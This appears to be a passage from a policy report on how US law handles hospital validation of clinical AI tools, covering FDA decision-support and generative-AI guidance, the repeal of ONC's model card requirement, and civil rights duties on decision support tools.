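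In its current guidance on these conditions, the FDA (2026) distinguishes a single measurement from a pattern. One blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. The agency accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings count as a pattern even when the software takes them from the health record.

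Independent review depends largely on what the maker discloses. The FDA recommends a plain description of the tool's inputs, its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, though makers may choose another way to make the basis of a recommendation clear. The description should let professionals judge whether the data represent their own patients and how well the tool might perform on them. This judgment from a written description is the closest the guidance comes to local validation, as it doesn't recommend measuring the tool's performance on those patients.

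Whether the FDA regulates a program as a device can depend on what its maker discloses. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the decisions aren't urgent, so doctors have time to consider the suggestions. The FDA still counts the program as a device because the maker doesn't say enough about the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or what drove each recommendation. If the maker supplied those details, the program could presumably leave the FDA's jurisdiction without becoming any more accurate.

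Tools for urgent decisions can't qualify, no matter how much their makers disclose. The FDA reasons that professionals under time pressure can't review the basis of a recommendation and are more likely to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, which is called automation bias.

When software meets all four conditions, its maker needs no FDA clearance and the agency never sees its accuracy figures. The maker is also the first to judge whether its software qualifies.

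### How the guidance changed

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA interpreted the conditions more strictly. It considered a program too specific to count as merely supporting a professional if the program gave a risk score for a specific disease or offered one recommendation instead of a list of options. Critics, including the chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added limits with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

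There is some evidence that developers weakened their products to stay outside the rules. The Reason Foundation, which favours less regulation, cites a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* as showing that developers avoid features such as specific probabilities. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wrote in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that developers of health record software had deliberately left out analytical functions that would have triggered an FDA review. If so, the strict reading produced little evidence about those functions, because hospitals never got them.

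The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, as the National Law Review noted. The most important change is that the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, but the agency doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements. Because this is a policy and not an exemption in the statute, the FDA could reverse it by issuing new guidance.

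In the examples, the policy covers a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours. It covers a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to trigger an immediate response. It also covers a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not one for back pain after an accident.

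The FDA also relaxed its view of what counts as medical information, which can now include information that doctors don't commonly discuss with each other or with patients, provided that well-accepted sources support its relevance. The agency still treats urgency as a reason why a professional can't review a recommendation, but no longer as a reason why the software isn't offering a recommendation at all. A second version, issued on January 29, removed two leftover references to the old approach.

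Lawyers and researchers disagree about the size of the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Goodman and Morgan's *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026) says the agency relaxed key device requirements. Cooley's description fits sepsis alarms, because they were devices before the updates and still are. The change is larger for longer-term predictions, such as a patient's risk over the coming months. Many of these can now reach hospitals without any FDA review, so a hospital's own test is one of the few checks on their accuracy.

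On January 7, the FDA also withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical device software, JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. The version of the decision support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to that document. The FDA doesn't appear to have revised the guidance since then. Its web page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still carried the January version in September.

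### A sepsis score, an image reader and a guideline reminder

The table applies the conditions to three common tools and to the readmission score described earlier. The FDA's examples include close equivalents of the three common tools. The entry for the readmission score is an inference from how the FDA treats other long-range predictions.

| Tool | Images, signals or patterns? | Supports a professional's decision? | Can the professional review the basis? | Result |
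|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score that sets off an alert | Depends on its inputs | No: it gives a specific diagnosis or directive | No: too urgent | Device |
| Program that marks abnormalities on a scan | Yes | No: it gives a specific diagnosis | Doesn't matter | Device |
| Reminder that a patient is due for breast screening under a guideline | No | Yes | Yes, if the software shows the guideline and the patient data it used | Not a device |
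| Score for readmission within a month | No, if it uses only diagnoses, single test results and past stays | Gives one output, but not an urgent one | Yes, if the maker explains the score | FDA probably won't enforce device rules |

The sepsis tools that Mass General Brigham and Tufts tested closely resemble the FDA's example because they are meant to warn staff about a life-threatening condition in time to act. Showing only a number instead of an alert might not change the answer, because the decision would be just as urgent. A sepsis score that analyses a series of vital signs may also fail the condition on patterns.

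A sepsis score can be a device even if it comes with a health record system that is not, because the FDA considers each function of a product separately. The score still may not have been through FDA review, since guidance isn't binding, a vendor may read the statute differently, and the FDA chooses which cases to pursue. A hospital can check the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices or ask the vendor for the clearance number.

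The FDA treats imaging software differently depending on whether it analyses the image itself or a person's description of it. A program that measures a tumour on a scan is a device. A program that turns the radiologist's written findings into a draft summary, including a diagnosis based on guidelines, falls under the new enforcement policy, provided that the radiologist reviews and finalises the summary.

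Even the reminder, the simplest case, can go wrong locally. If the software looks for past mammograms in the wrong part of the record, it will remind doctors about patients who have already had one. The FDA doesn't review reminders of this kind, so only the vendor or the hospital could find the error.

### Why clearance puts no duty on the hospital

Clearance lets a manufacturer sell a product. The hospital that buys it is not a party to the decision, and none of the 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval processes requires the hospital to repeat the manufacturer's tests. The manufacturer's instructions may recommend a local test before launch, but that recommendation doesn't create a federal duty for the hospital.

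This reflects a long-standing division of labour in which the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate the practice of medicine by licensing doctors and hospitals. Congress wrote part of this division into the Act. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* quotes a clause that stops the Act from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A doctor may therefore use a tool on a 16-year-old even if the FDA cleared it for adults. The maker's evidence provides little information about such a patient, so a local test would be especially useful, but the device rules don't require one.

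The clause protects doctors' decisions and doesn't mention testing by hospitals, so it may not rule out every federal requirement to test. Congress could create one, or another agency could do so under its own powers over hospitals. Device law places a few duties on hospitals, such as reporting certain deaths and injuries, but these begin after something has gone wrong.

### Updates under a change control plan

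A local test covers only the version of the tool that was tested. The device rules were originally written for products that would stay much the same after sale, and a maker that wanted to change one significantly had to go back to the FDA. AI developers want to retrain their models often, which would mean a new submission each time.

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a device change it in specified ways without a new submission to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. For example, a company might plan to retrain its bleeding-detection program every year on new scans, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. A change outside the plan may still need the FDA's approval.

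The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019 and accepted the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress explicitly authorised them in 2022. The FDA issued guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024 and a final version in August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

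The plans don't require testing at each hospital. They can require the maker to meet performance requirements and tell users about changes, but the maker can use its own test data to show that the tool performs as required. If a plan let the maker tune the tool separately to each hospital's patients, a sensible assessment would have to use that hospital's data, but that need would come from the particular plan.

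The plans give hospitals a reason to test more often. An update that the FDA authorized in advance can improve the tool on average but make it worse for one hospital's patients. After the update, the hospital's original test results apply to a version it no longer runs. A hospital can ask in its contract for notice of each update and time to repeat the test before the new version goes live.

### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

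Many hospitals also build their own AI tools. Hospital teams developed Duke's Sepsis Watch and the kidney ultrasound program in Toronto. It isn't obvious whether an American hospital that uses its own sepsis alarm only on its own patients has to meet the FDA's requirements for manufacturers.

The definition of a device depends on the product's purpose and makes no exception for hospitals, which supports regulating the software they develop. The FDA has long held that digital health technologies intended for a medical purpose are subject to device requirements, according to a JD Supra article on hospital-developed software. ArentFox Schiff's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* also warns that building or deploying AI tools can trigger existing device obligations.

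In practice the FDA has shown little interest in enforcing this. Thompson calls the matter a conundrum for the agency because it doesn't have the staff to inspect hospital IT departments. He also reads FDA guidance on medical device data systems as exempting software that a hospital develops for its own use, but says the line between exempt and non-exempt systems is not always clear. A hospital that relies on this reading is relying partly on the FDA's continued lack of interest in enforcement.

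A hospital could also argue that an in-house tool is part of how its doctors practise medicine rather than a product it sells. Laboratories made a similar argument about tests they design and run themselves. The FDA tried to bring those tests fully under the device rules, but a federal court struck down the regulation in 2025 and the agency rescinded it. The comparison is imperfect because Congress has dealt with medical software directly and left much of it within the definition of a device. The argument weakens if a hospital licenses its tool to others, because the hospital then looks much more like a manufacturer.

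The uncertainty matters less for local validation than it might seem, because a team that develops a model from its own hospital's records already has the data for a local test and will usually have run some version of it. An in-house tool may still lack an outside check on whether the team tested it properly. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports Gottlieb's proposal that Congress create a separate framework for AI built in academic medical centres.

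### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative tools are hard to review this way because nobody can list everything a user might type or the software might answer. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual approach, which relies on testing a representative sample. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper (docket FDA-2026-N-7874) with 26 questions about what to do instead.

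The FDA had little experience with such products. In June, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative device. Innolitics points to a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model to hold a conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content, so whether it counts as a generative device depends on the definition.

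The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully on its own. In the examples that Innolitics reproduces, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although both are only advice. In the same examples, software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

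The FDA would look at how the software behaves in practice. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a chatbot that tells a patient exactly what to do is just as directive if it adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

Covington points out that the scheme doesn't help a developer work out whether a tool is a device, and that the FDA hasn't explained how the two scales relate to Classes I, II and III.

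The FDA suggests that testing before sale borrow from how medicine assesses doctors. The maker would first put the software through standard tests of skills such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role and admitting uncertainty. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods: running the software on past patients' data, "shadow deployment", conversations with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, or a prospective study. A prospective study wouldn't always be necessary.

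Shadow deployment is another name for a silent trial, so the paper does consider testing where clinicians would use the tool. But the maker would run the trial to win authorisation, and could do so at one hospital or a few. The FDA also wants makers to test the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", not the underlying language model alone. That helps a hospital that installs the standard version, but it helps less if the hospital adds its own instructions or connects the tool to its records in an unusual way, because the maker won't have tested that setup.

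The paper's discussion of monitoring comes closest to addressing the hospital's role. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, although clinicians and health care institutions might have a part. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how these responsibilities should be divided. Hall Render advises organisations that use generative tools to plan for local validation, but this is the law firm's advice, not an FDA proposal.

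The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers and has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a fair point about drift and updates, but monitoring finds errors after clinicians have started to rely on the tool. The exchange would therefore make it more important for a hospital to run its own test before using the tool. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed something similar for other devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it.

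None of this changes current requirements. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and not a statement of the evidence the agency expects from makers. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Lenz thinks the suggestions for review before sale fit existing law but those for monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among lawyers about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

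The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the current fiscal year, but its earlier work on AI suggests a final version could take much longer. It published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the resulting guidance on their life cycle is still a draft.

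## The federal disclosure rule for health record software and its repeal

Many hospitals get their risk scores with their health record software, and some of these scores never go through FDA review. Since January 1, 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified record software to disclose to hospitals what each predictive tool they supply is for, what data they built it from and how it performed in tests. The rule also requires them to manage the tool's risks. Both requirements end on December 28, 2026.

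### How a voluntary program reaches nearly every hospital

Congress authorised the certification program in 2009. To get a certificate, a developer submits its product to a testing laboratory and a certification body, both authorised by ONC. They check the product against ONC's criteria, most of which are functions the software must have, such as receiving a patient's summary from another hospital. Under a 2016 law, developers must also meet continuing conditions to keep the certificate.

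Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's data exchange program, the Promoting Interoperability Program. Hospitals that don't meet the program's requirements can lose part of their Medicare payment. In a 2021 survey that ONC cites, 96% of hospitals reported having a certified system.

Developers can skip some certification criteria, but Medicare's definition of certified software includes a core set that ONC calls the "Base EHR" (electronic health record). ONC (2024) adopted a new criterion for decision support in its HTI-1 rule, which was meant partly to make algorithms more transparent. According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), this criterion replaced an older one in the core set on January 1, 2025. A developer that ignored it would have put its customers' participation in the Medicare program at risk.

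The criterion applies only to developers. A hospital has to use certified software, but it doesn't have to turn on the predictive tools that come with it, read what the developer discloses about them, or test them on its own patients.

### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 calls the facts that a developer must disclose "source attributes". Together, they are often called a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for developers, reproduces the regulation (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)), which lists 31 attributes for predictive tools in nine groups. Developers can mark some of them as unavailable.

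| Group | Number | What the developer discloses | Can be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded the technical work, what the output is and what type it is | None |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision | None |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Tasks, situations or patients the tool isn't suited to; known risks and limits | None |
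| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, how representative they were, which personal characteristics the tool uses, and how relevant the data are to the intended setting | None |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and to reduce bias | None |
| External validation process | 4 | Where the test data came from, who ran the test, how representative the data were and how the test worked | All 4 |
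| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in data from elsewhere; studies of patients' outcomes | 3: both results from elsewhere, and the outcome studies |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often validity and fairness are monitored; validity and fairness in local data | 2: both results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the tool is updated, and how often its performance is corrected | Both |

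Validity means roughly how accurate the tool is, and fairness means whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. The regulation doesn't specify a measure for either, so one developer could report an AUC and another a sensitivity, which a hospital would have trouble comparing. It also doesn't set a minimum, so a developer could disclose that its tool is barely better than chance and still meet the disclosure requirement.

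The descriptions must be complete, up to date and in plain language, but the software only has to show them to "a limited set of identified users". A hospital could give access only to the committee that approves AI tools. HTI-1 therefore didn't require developers to show a model card to every doctor who receives an alert.

### Results in local data

The two attributes on local data are the closest the rule comes to requiring local validation. A developer that has tested its tool at a customer's hospital can report the result there, but one that hasn't can mark both attributes as unavailable. Developers that haven't done external validation can do the same for the attributes that cover it. In all, developers can mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including most of those that would help a hospital judge whether the tool will be as accurate on its own patients.

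Suppose a company builds a readmission score from the records of three city hospitals and gets an AUC of 0.78 on some of those records, which it set aside for testing. On the model card, the company has to report that result, describe the patients and explain how relevant the data are to the hospitals it expects to use the score. It can mark external validation, local results and outcome studies as unavailable. The card would meet the rule, but a rural hospital reading it would see only how the score performed at those three hospitals.

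Even an accurate card can mislead a hospital. A card with Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model, for example, would not have shown how much worse the model would do on Michigan's patients.

A blank entry can still be useful, because a committee that sees "not available" next to local validity knows that nobody has done that test. The software must also let authorised users add to or change the card, so a hospital that runs its own test can record the result next to the developer's figures, though the regulation doesn't require anyone to do so.

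### Developers' risk management

HTI-1 also requires developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. They must analyse risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce the risks they find. They must also have policies for governing the tools, including how they acquire, manage and use data.

The developer of a sepsis score might find that it becomes unreliable when a laboratory result is missing, and change the software to show a warning instead of a number. The regulation leaves the method to the developer. It doesn't require an analysis for each hospital, so the developer might never learn that one hospital's laboratory reports results in a different unit.

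The duty continues after certification. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes a separate requirement that developers routinely review and update their risk management practices and source attributes. When a developer retrains a tool, a hospital that has kept a copy of the old card can therefore compare its figures with the new ones.

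### Tools outside the rule

The developer's duties to fill in the card and manage risks cover only predictive tools that it supplies as part of its certified product. A tool built by another company is covered if the record developer supplies it, but not if the hospital buys it separately and connects it to the record system. The rule also doesn't cover the hospital's own tools or most programs that read scans, since hospitals often buy those programs from separate companies.

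The record software has to provide a place to enter source attributes for tools from other suppliers, but nobody has to enter any. ONC had considered requiring the software to flag when these attributes were missing, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as saying it did not finalise this requirement. A hospital could therefore find an empty card with no explanation.

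Tools based on published research or guidelines have a separate list of 13 attributes, which includes a citation but no measure of accuracy. A doctor could look up the guideline behind a breast screening reminder, but the card wouldn't show how often the reminder went to women who had already had a mammogram.

These limits left a gap even before the repeal. The FDA usually reviews software that reads medical images, but some long-range risk scores sold by independent companies needed neither FDA clearance nor a model card. A hospital that bought one had to rely on its contract or its own test, as hospitals will soon have to do for many of the scores that come with their record software.

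### The repeal

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final version, issued on October 26, 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. ONC "significantly scaled back its approach" (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it kept the repeal of the model card and risk management requirements.

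The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 as document 2026-21943. It takes effect on December 28, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office. The decision support changes are probably not among those three, because ONC had proposed the main effective date for them. Nonalgorithmic also gives December 28 as the end of both duties.

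ONC had already relaxed its enforcement of other certification requirements. The notices described in its proposal cover testing in real-world use, reports on how customers use the software, and certain demographic fields. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) also reports that ONC declined to use its own review powers over breaches tied solely to HTI-1's January 1, 2026 compliance date, which was for updates to newer standards. The model card requirement had begun a year earlier. These measures didn't cancel it, so developers must meet it until December 28, though ONC has little reason to pursue a developer over a requirement it is about to abolish.

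### ONC's reasons

HTI-5 is part of the Trump administration's wider effort to reduce regulation. When ONC adopted the decision support criterion, it cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on the risks of AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025. ONC also wants the certification program to focus on exchanging health records between systems, and model cards contribute little to that.

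ONC also objected on practical grounds, arguing at the proposal stage that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. In the final rule, Nonalgorithmic reports, ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal civil rights rule. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

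Developers had complained about the work and the deadlines since HTI-1. They also told ONC that the decision support criterion was costly because their software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of health data. ONC agreed that some of these items, such as phone numbers, were unlikely to help predict anything. That is a good reason to narrow the list, but it has little to do with whether developers should disclose how accurate their tools are.

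The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, not just its model card provisions, will save $1.55 billion. That total covers an unlimited future. Pennic reports savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, with later years discounted at 7%, and dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives roughly $1.55 billion. The estimate was $1.53 billion at the proposal stage, when ONC planned to remove 20 more criteria, so either those criteria added little to the savings or ONC changed its calculations.

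The savings go to developers. In the proposal, ONC expected no costs from the changes beyond the time people would spend reading them, so it didn't count the work of hospitals that will each have to ask vendors for the same information. If hospitals keep asking after the repeal, a developer may have to answer many separate questionnaires instead of writing one model card for all its customers, which could erase some of the savings.

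### The objections

A large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed the repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic. This doesn't show what most hospitals think, since people choose whether to comment. Some commenters made a strong reply to ONC's point about clinicians, arguing that the cards' real users are the hospital staff who buy AI tools, approve them and oversee their safety.

The regulation supports this argument because it required access only for a limited set of users. A committee might read a card once before a tool goes live and again after an update. Those readings would barely affect a count of how often doctors open cards while treating patients, even if the card had led the committee to reject the tool. ONC proposed the repeal less than a year after the requirement began, which left it little time to see whether hospitals would learn to use the cards.

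The National Rural Health Association told ONC in its comments on HTI-5 that it had supported HTI-1 partly because that rule improved algorithm transparency. The association's members include small rural hospitals, which often have too few cases to test a tool quickly and so depend more on evidence from elsewhere. However, the model card gave them only as much of that evidence as the developer had.

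Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement anyway, leaving the safety of algorithms to the FDA and the civil rights rule. The FDA has authority over sepsis alarms and other devices, but its review doesn't replace a card that a hospital can read. The FDA probably won't review a readmission score at all. The civil rights rule deals with discrimination, so it may not cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for every group of patients.

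### What remains

The decision support criterion remains in a reduced form. Pennic lists the paragraphs on source attributes and risk management as removed, along with the duty to keep both up to date. The remaining requirements cover how decision support works in the software, such as letting authorised staff choose which tools to switch on and showing the output while a clinician is using the record. Certified software will still have to support predictive tools, but its developer won't have to disclose the tools' accuracy to keep the certificate.

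Developers may keep publishing the cards voluntarily. ONC predicted in the proposal that developers would not change how they build the features covered by certification, because many of these are now standard. That is plausible for functions that clinicians use every day, such as comparing two lists of a patient's medications, but less plausible for model cards if, as ONC also argues, clinicians rarely open them. Companies with poor results or no external validation have a reason to stop publishing, even if others continue in order to show their good results.

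The record software industry has made no joint promise to continue these disclosures. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed several of the changes on the day the rule came out and said it was still evaluating the rest. Its statement doesn't mention model cards. Some developers still have a reason to disclose similar facts, since doing so can keep their tools outside the FDA's device rules, but that reason doesn't apply to every tool.

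Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. A hospital could go further than HTI-1 by not accepting "not available" for external validation, or by requiring the vendor to help test the tool on the hospital's own records. It can also save copies of the current cards before a software update removes them, so that it can compare the developer's original figures with its own if a tool's performance later changes.

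## Federal duties on hospitals themselves

The FDA's device rules and ONC's certification program apply to the companies that make software. Hospitals themselves must follow the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination and the conditions for receiving Medicare payments. Neither expressly requires a hospital to measure how accurate an AI tool is, though an official enforcing either could ask what the hospital knows about a tool. A stricter law requires hospital laboratories to check most new tests on site, even after the FDA has cleared them.

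### The ban on discrimination through decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Any provider that takes Medicare payments must comply, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out, so the ban applies to nearly every hospital. In May 2024 HHS issued new regulations under Section 1557. One of them, 45 CFR 92.210, extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools".

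HHS defines these tools as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law firm's summary, lists examples including flowcharts, formulas, calculators and software in medical devices. A sepsis alarm, a program that reads scans and a readmission score all fit the definition. The regulation applies whether or not the FDA has cleared the tool and whether the hospital bought or built it, so it covers many tools that ONC's disclosure rule did not.

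A hospital has three duties under the regulation:

1. It must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify the tools it uses that have inputs measuring any of the six traits.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using it.

The first duty took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two on May 1, 2025. Manatt reports that HHS added those two after commenters described how hard it is to find out whether a tool has discriminatory features.

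The second duty covers a large share of predictive tools because age and sex are routine inputs. A hospital whose readmission score uses age, for example, should have that score on its list. But as worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and a tool can treat groups unequally without using any of the six traits. Suppose a program offers extra nursing support to the patients with the highest past medical bills. Members of a group that has had less access to care will have lower bills than equally sick people in other groups, so the program will pass them over. The first duty still applies to that program, but on a literal reading the other two don't. DLA Piper notes that the regulation doesn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in health care AI.

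### What HHS considers reasonable

The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained these duties to health care organisations in a letter of January 10, 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The letter is guidance, and the office sent it ten days before the change of administration, so the office's current leaders may read the regulation more narrowly.

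The letter suggests that hospitals identify risky tools by reading HHS's discussion of known problems, searching medical journals, consulting registries of AI tools and asking vendors which inputs their products use. None of these steps requires running a tool on patient records.

The office judges each hospital's efforts case by case. It may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources
- what information about the tool was available at the time
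- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it
- what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools

The office would probably expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small one without them. A hospital that customises a model may also face questions. Mass General Brigham trained Epic's sepsis model on its own records, so it couldn't rely only on the developer's analysis of the standard version.

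The letter's suggestions for mitigation include written policies, staff training, a way for staff to override a tool and report its decisions, and telling patients about tools that pose a risk. Hospitals could also audit how tools perform in "real world" scenarios, which is the suggestion closest to local validation. The letter says the regulation doesn't require any particular one of these steps.

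One example is an equation that estimates kidney function and gives a different result when the doctor records the patient as Black. According to the letter, its use has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital can switch to a newer equation that leaves race out. If it keeps the old one, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black don't lose referrals as a result.

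The letter also treats pulse oximeters as tools that may call for mitigation. These fingertip clips measure blood oxygen and can give readings that are too high for patients with darker skin. They fit the regulation's wording less well because they have no input for race. If the office applies the duty to oximeters, it could hardly exempt a program that reads scans just because its only input is an image.

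### Equal accuracy and good accuracy

Section 92.210 concerns differences between groups, so it does little about a tool that performs equally badly for everyone. Epic's first sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at Michigan. If it had missed 67% in every group, HHS would have had little to object to under the regulation. A tool that missed 10% of cases among men and 25% among women could raise a question under the regulation, even though it would find far more cases in both groups.

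The letter describes only one test in any detail. It suggests that hospitals check whether a tool's output varies with a patient's race, sex, age or other protected trait. For example, staff could enter an invented patient twice, once as a 40-year-old and once as an 80-year-old with the same vital signs, and see whether the score changes. This takes minutes and needs no real patients. A change shows that the tool uses age, but not whether using age is justified, which depends on how often real patients of each age develop the condition.

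Tufts needed real outcomes to find that Epic's revised model ranked older patients less accurately. Even that finding might not oblige a hospital to act, because the letter says that using age is more likely than using race to have a sound clinical purpose and may not require extensive mitigation.

### When the duty might call for local data

Section 92.210 does not generally require a hospital to analyse its own data, because it requires only reasonable efforts and HHS has declined to prescribe any. In some situations, however, a hospital would struggle to show reasonable efforts without looking at its records.

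The clearest case is a hospital that keeps using a tool with a published racial disparity. If it keeps the old kidney equation and tells doctors to refer patients regardless of the race adjustment, it can only check whether they do by looking at its referral records. That check is a local data analysis, but it measures the doctors' decisions, not the equation's accuracy. A large hospital that includes race in a model it built itself would be in a similar position, because it has no vendor to ask and its staff already have the data.

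A hospital may also have to test a tool because it has no other way to learn what inputs the tool uses. The letter suggests that a hospital's IT staff could develop such tests if the vendor won't disclose the inputs. ONC pointed to the civil rights rule when it repealed the model card requirement, but the repeal makes that rule harder to follow because developers will no longer have to list the personal characteristics their tools use.

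Small numbers limit what a hospital can learn from analyzing a tool's performance by group. Suppose a hospital has 300 sepsis cases in a year, 30 of them in one ethnic group. If the tool catches 24 of the 30, its sensitivity for that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The hospital might not be able to distinguish a tool that was clearly worse for this group from one that wasn't. A small hospital could reasonably conclude that it would learn more from published evidence from larger hospitals.

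HHS does not appear to have announced any enforcement action against a hospital under section 92.210, so no settlement or ruling shows what it would treat as a violation. Its civil rights office can investigate complaints or review a hospital on its own initiative, and it usually seeks a voluntary agreement. As a last resort, HHS can end the hospital's federal funding. Patients are unlikely to complain, though, because few know that a score influenced their care, and even fewer could compare it with other patients' scores.

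### The 2026 change to Title VI

On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money. A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its purpose. The program that selects patients by their past bills would be an example.

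HHS removed, among other provisions, a ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. The final rule took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people. It follows an executive order against disparate-impact liability and a similar December rule from the Department of Justice (2025). A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law.

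The rule doesn't amend section 92.210, which belongs to a separate set of regulations, and LeadingAge describes the changes as limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its grounds of discrimination from older laws, including Title VI for race, colour and national origin. HHS now holds that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. It could take the same view of race under Section 1557, which would narrow "the risk of discrimination" that a hospital must mitigate.

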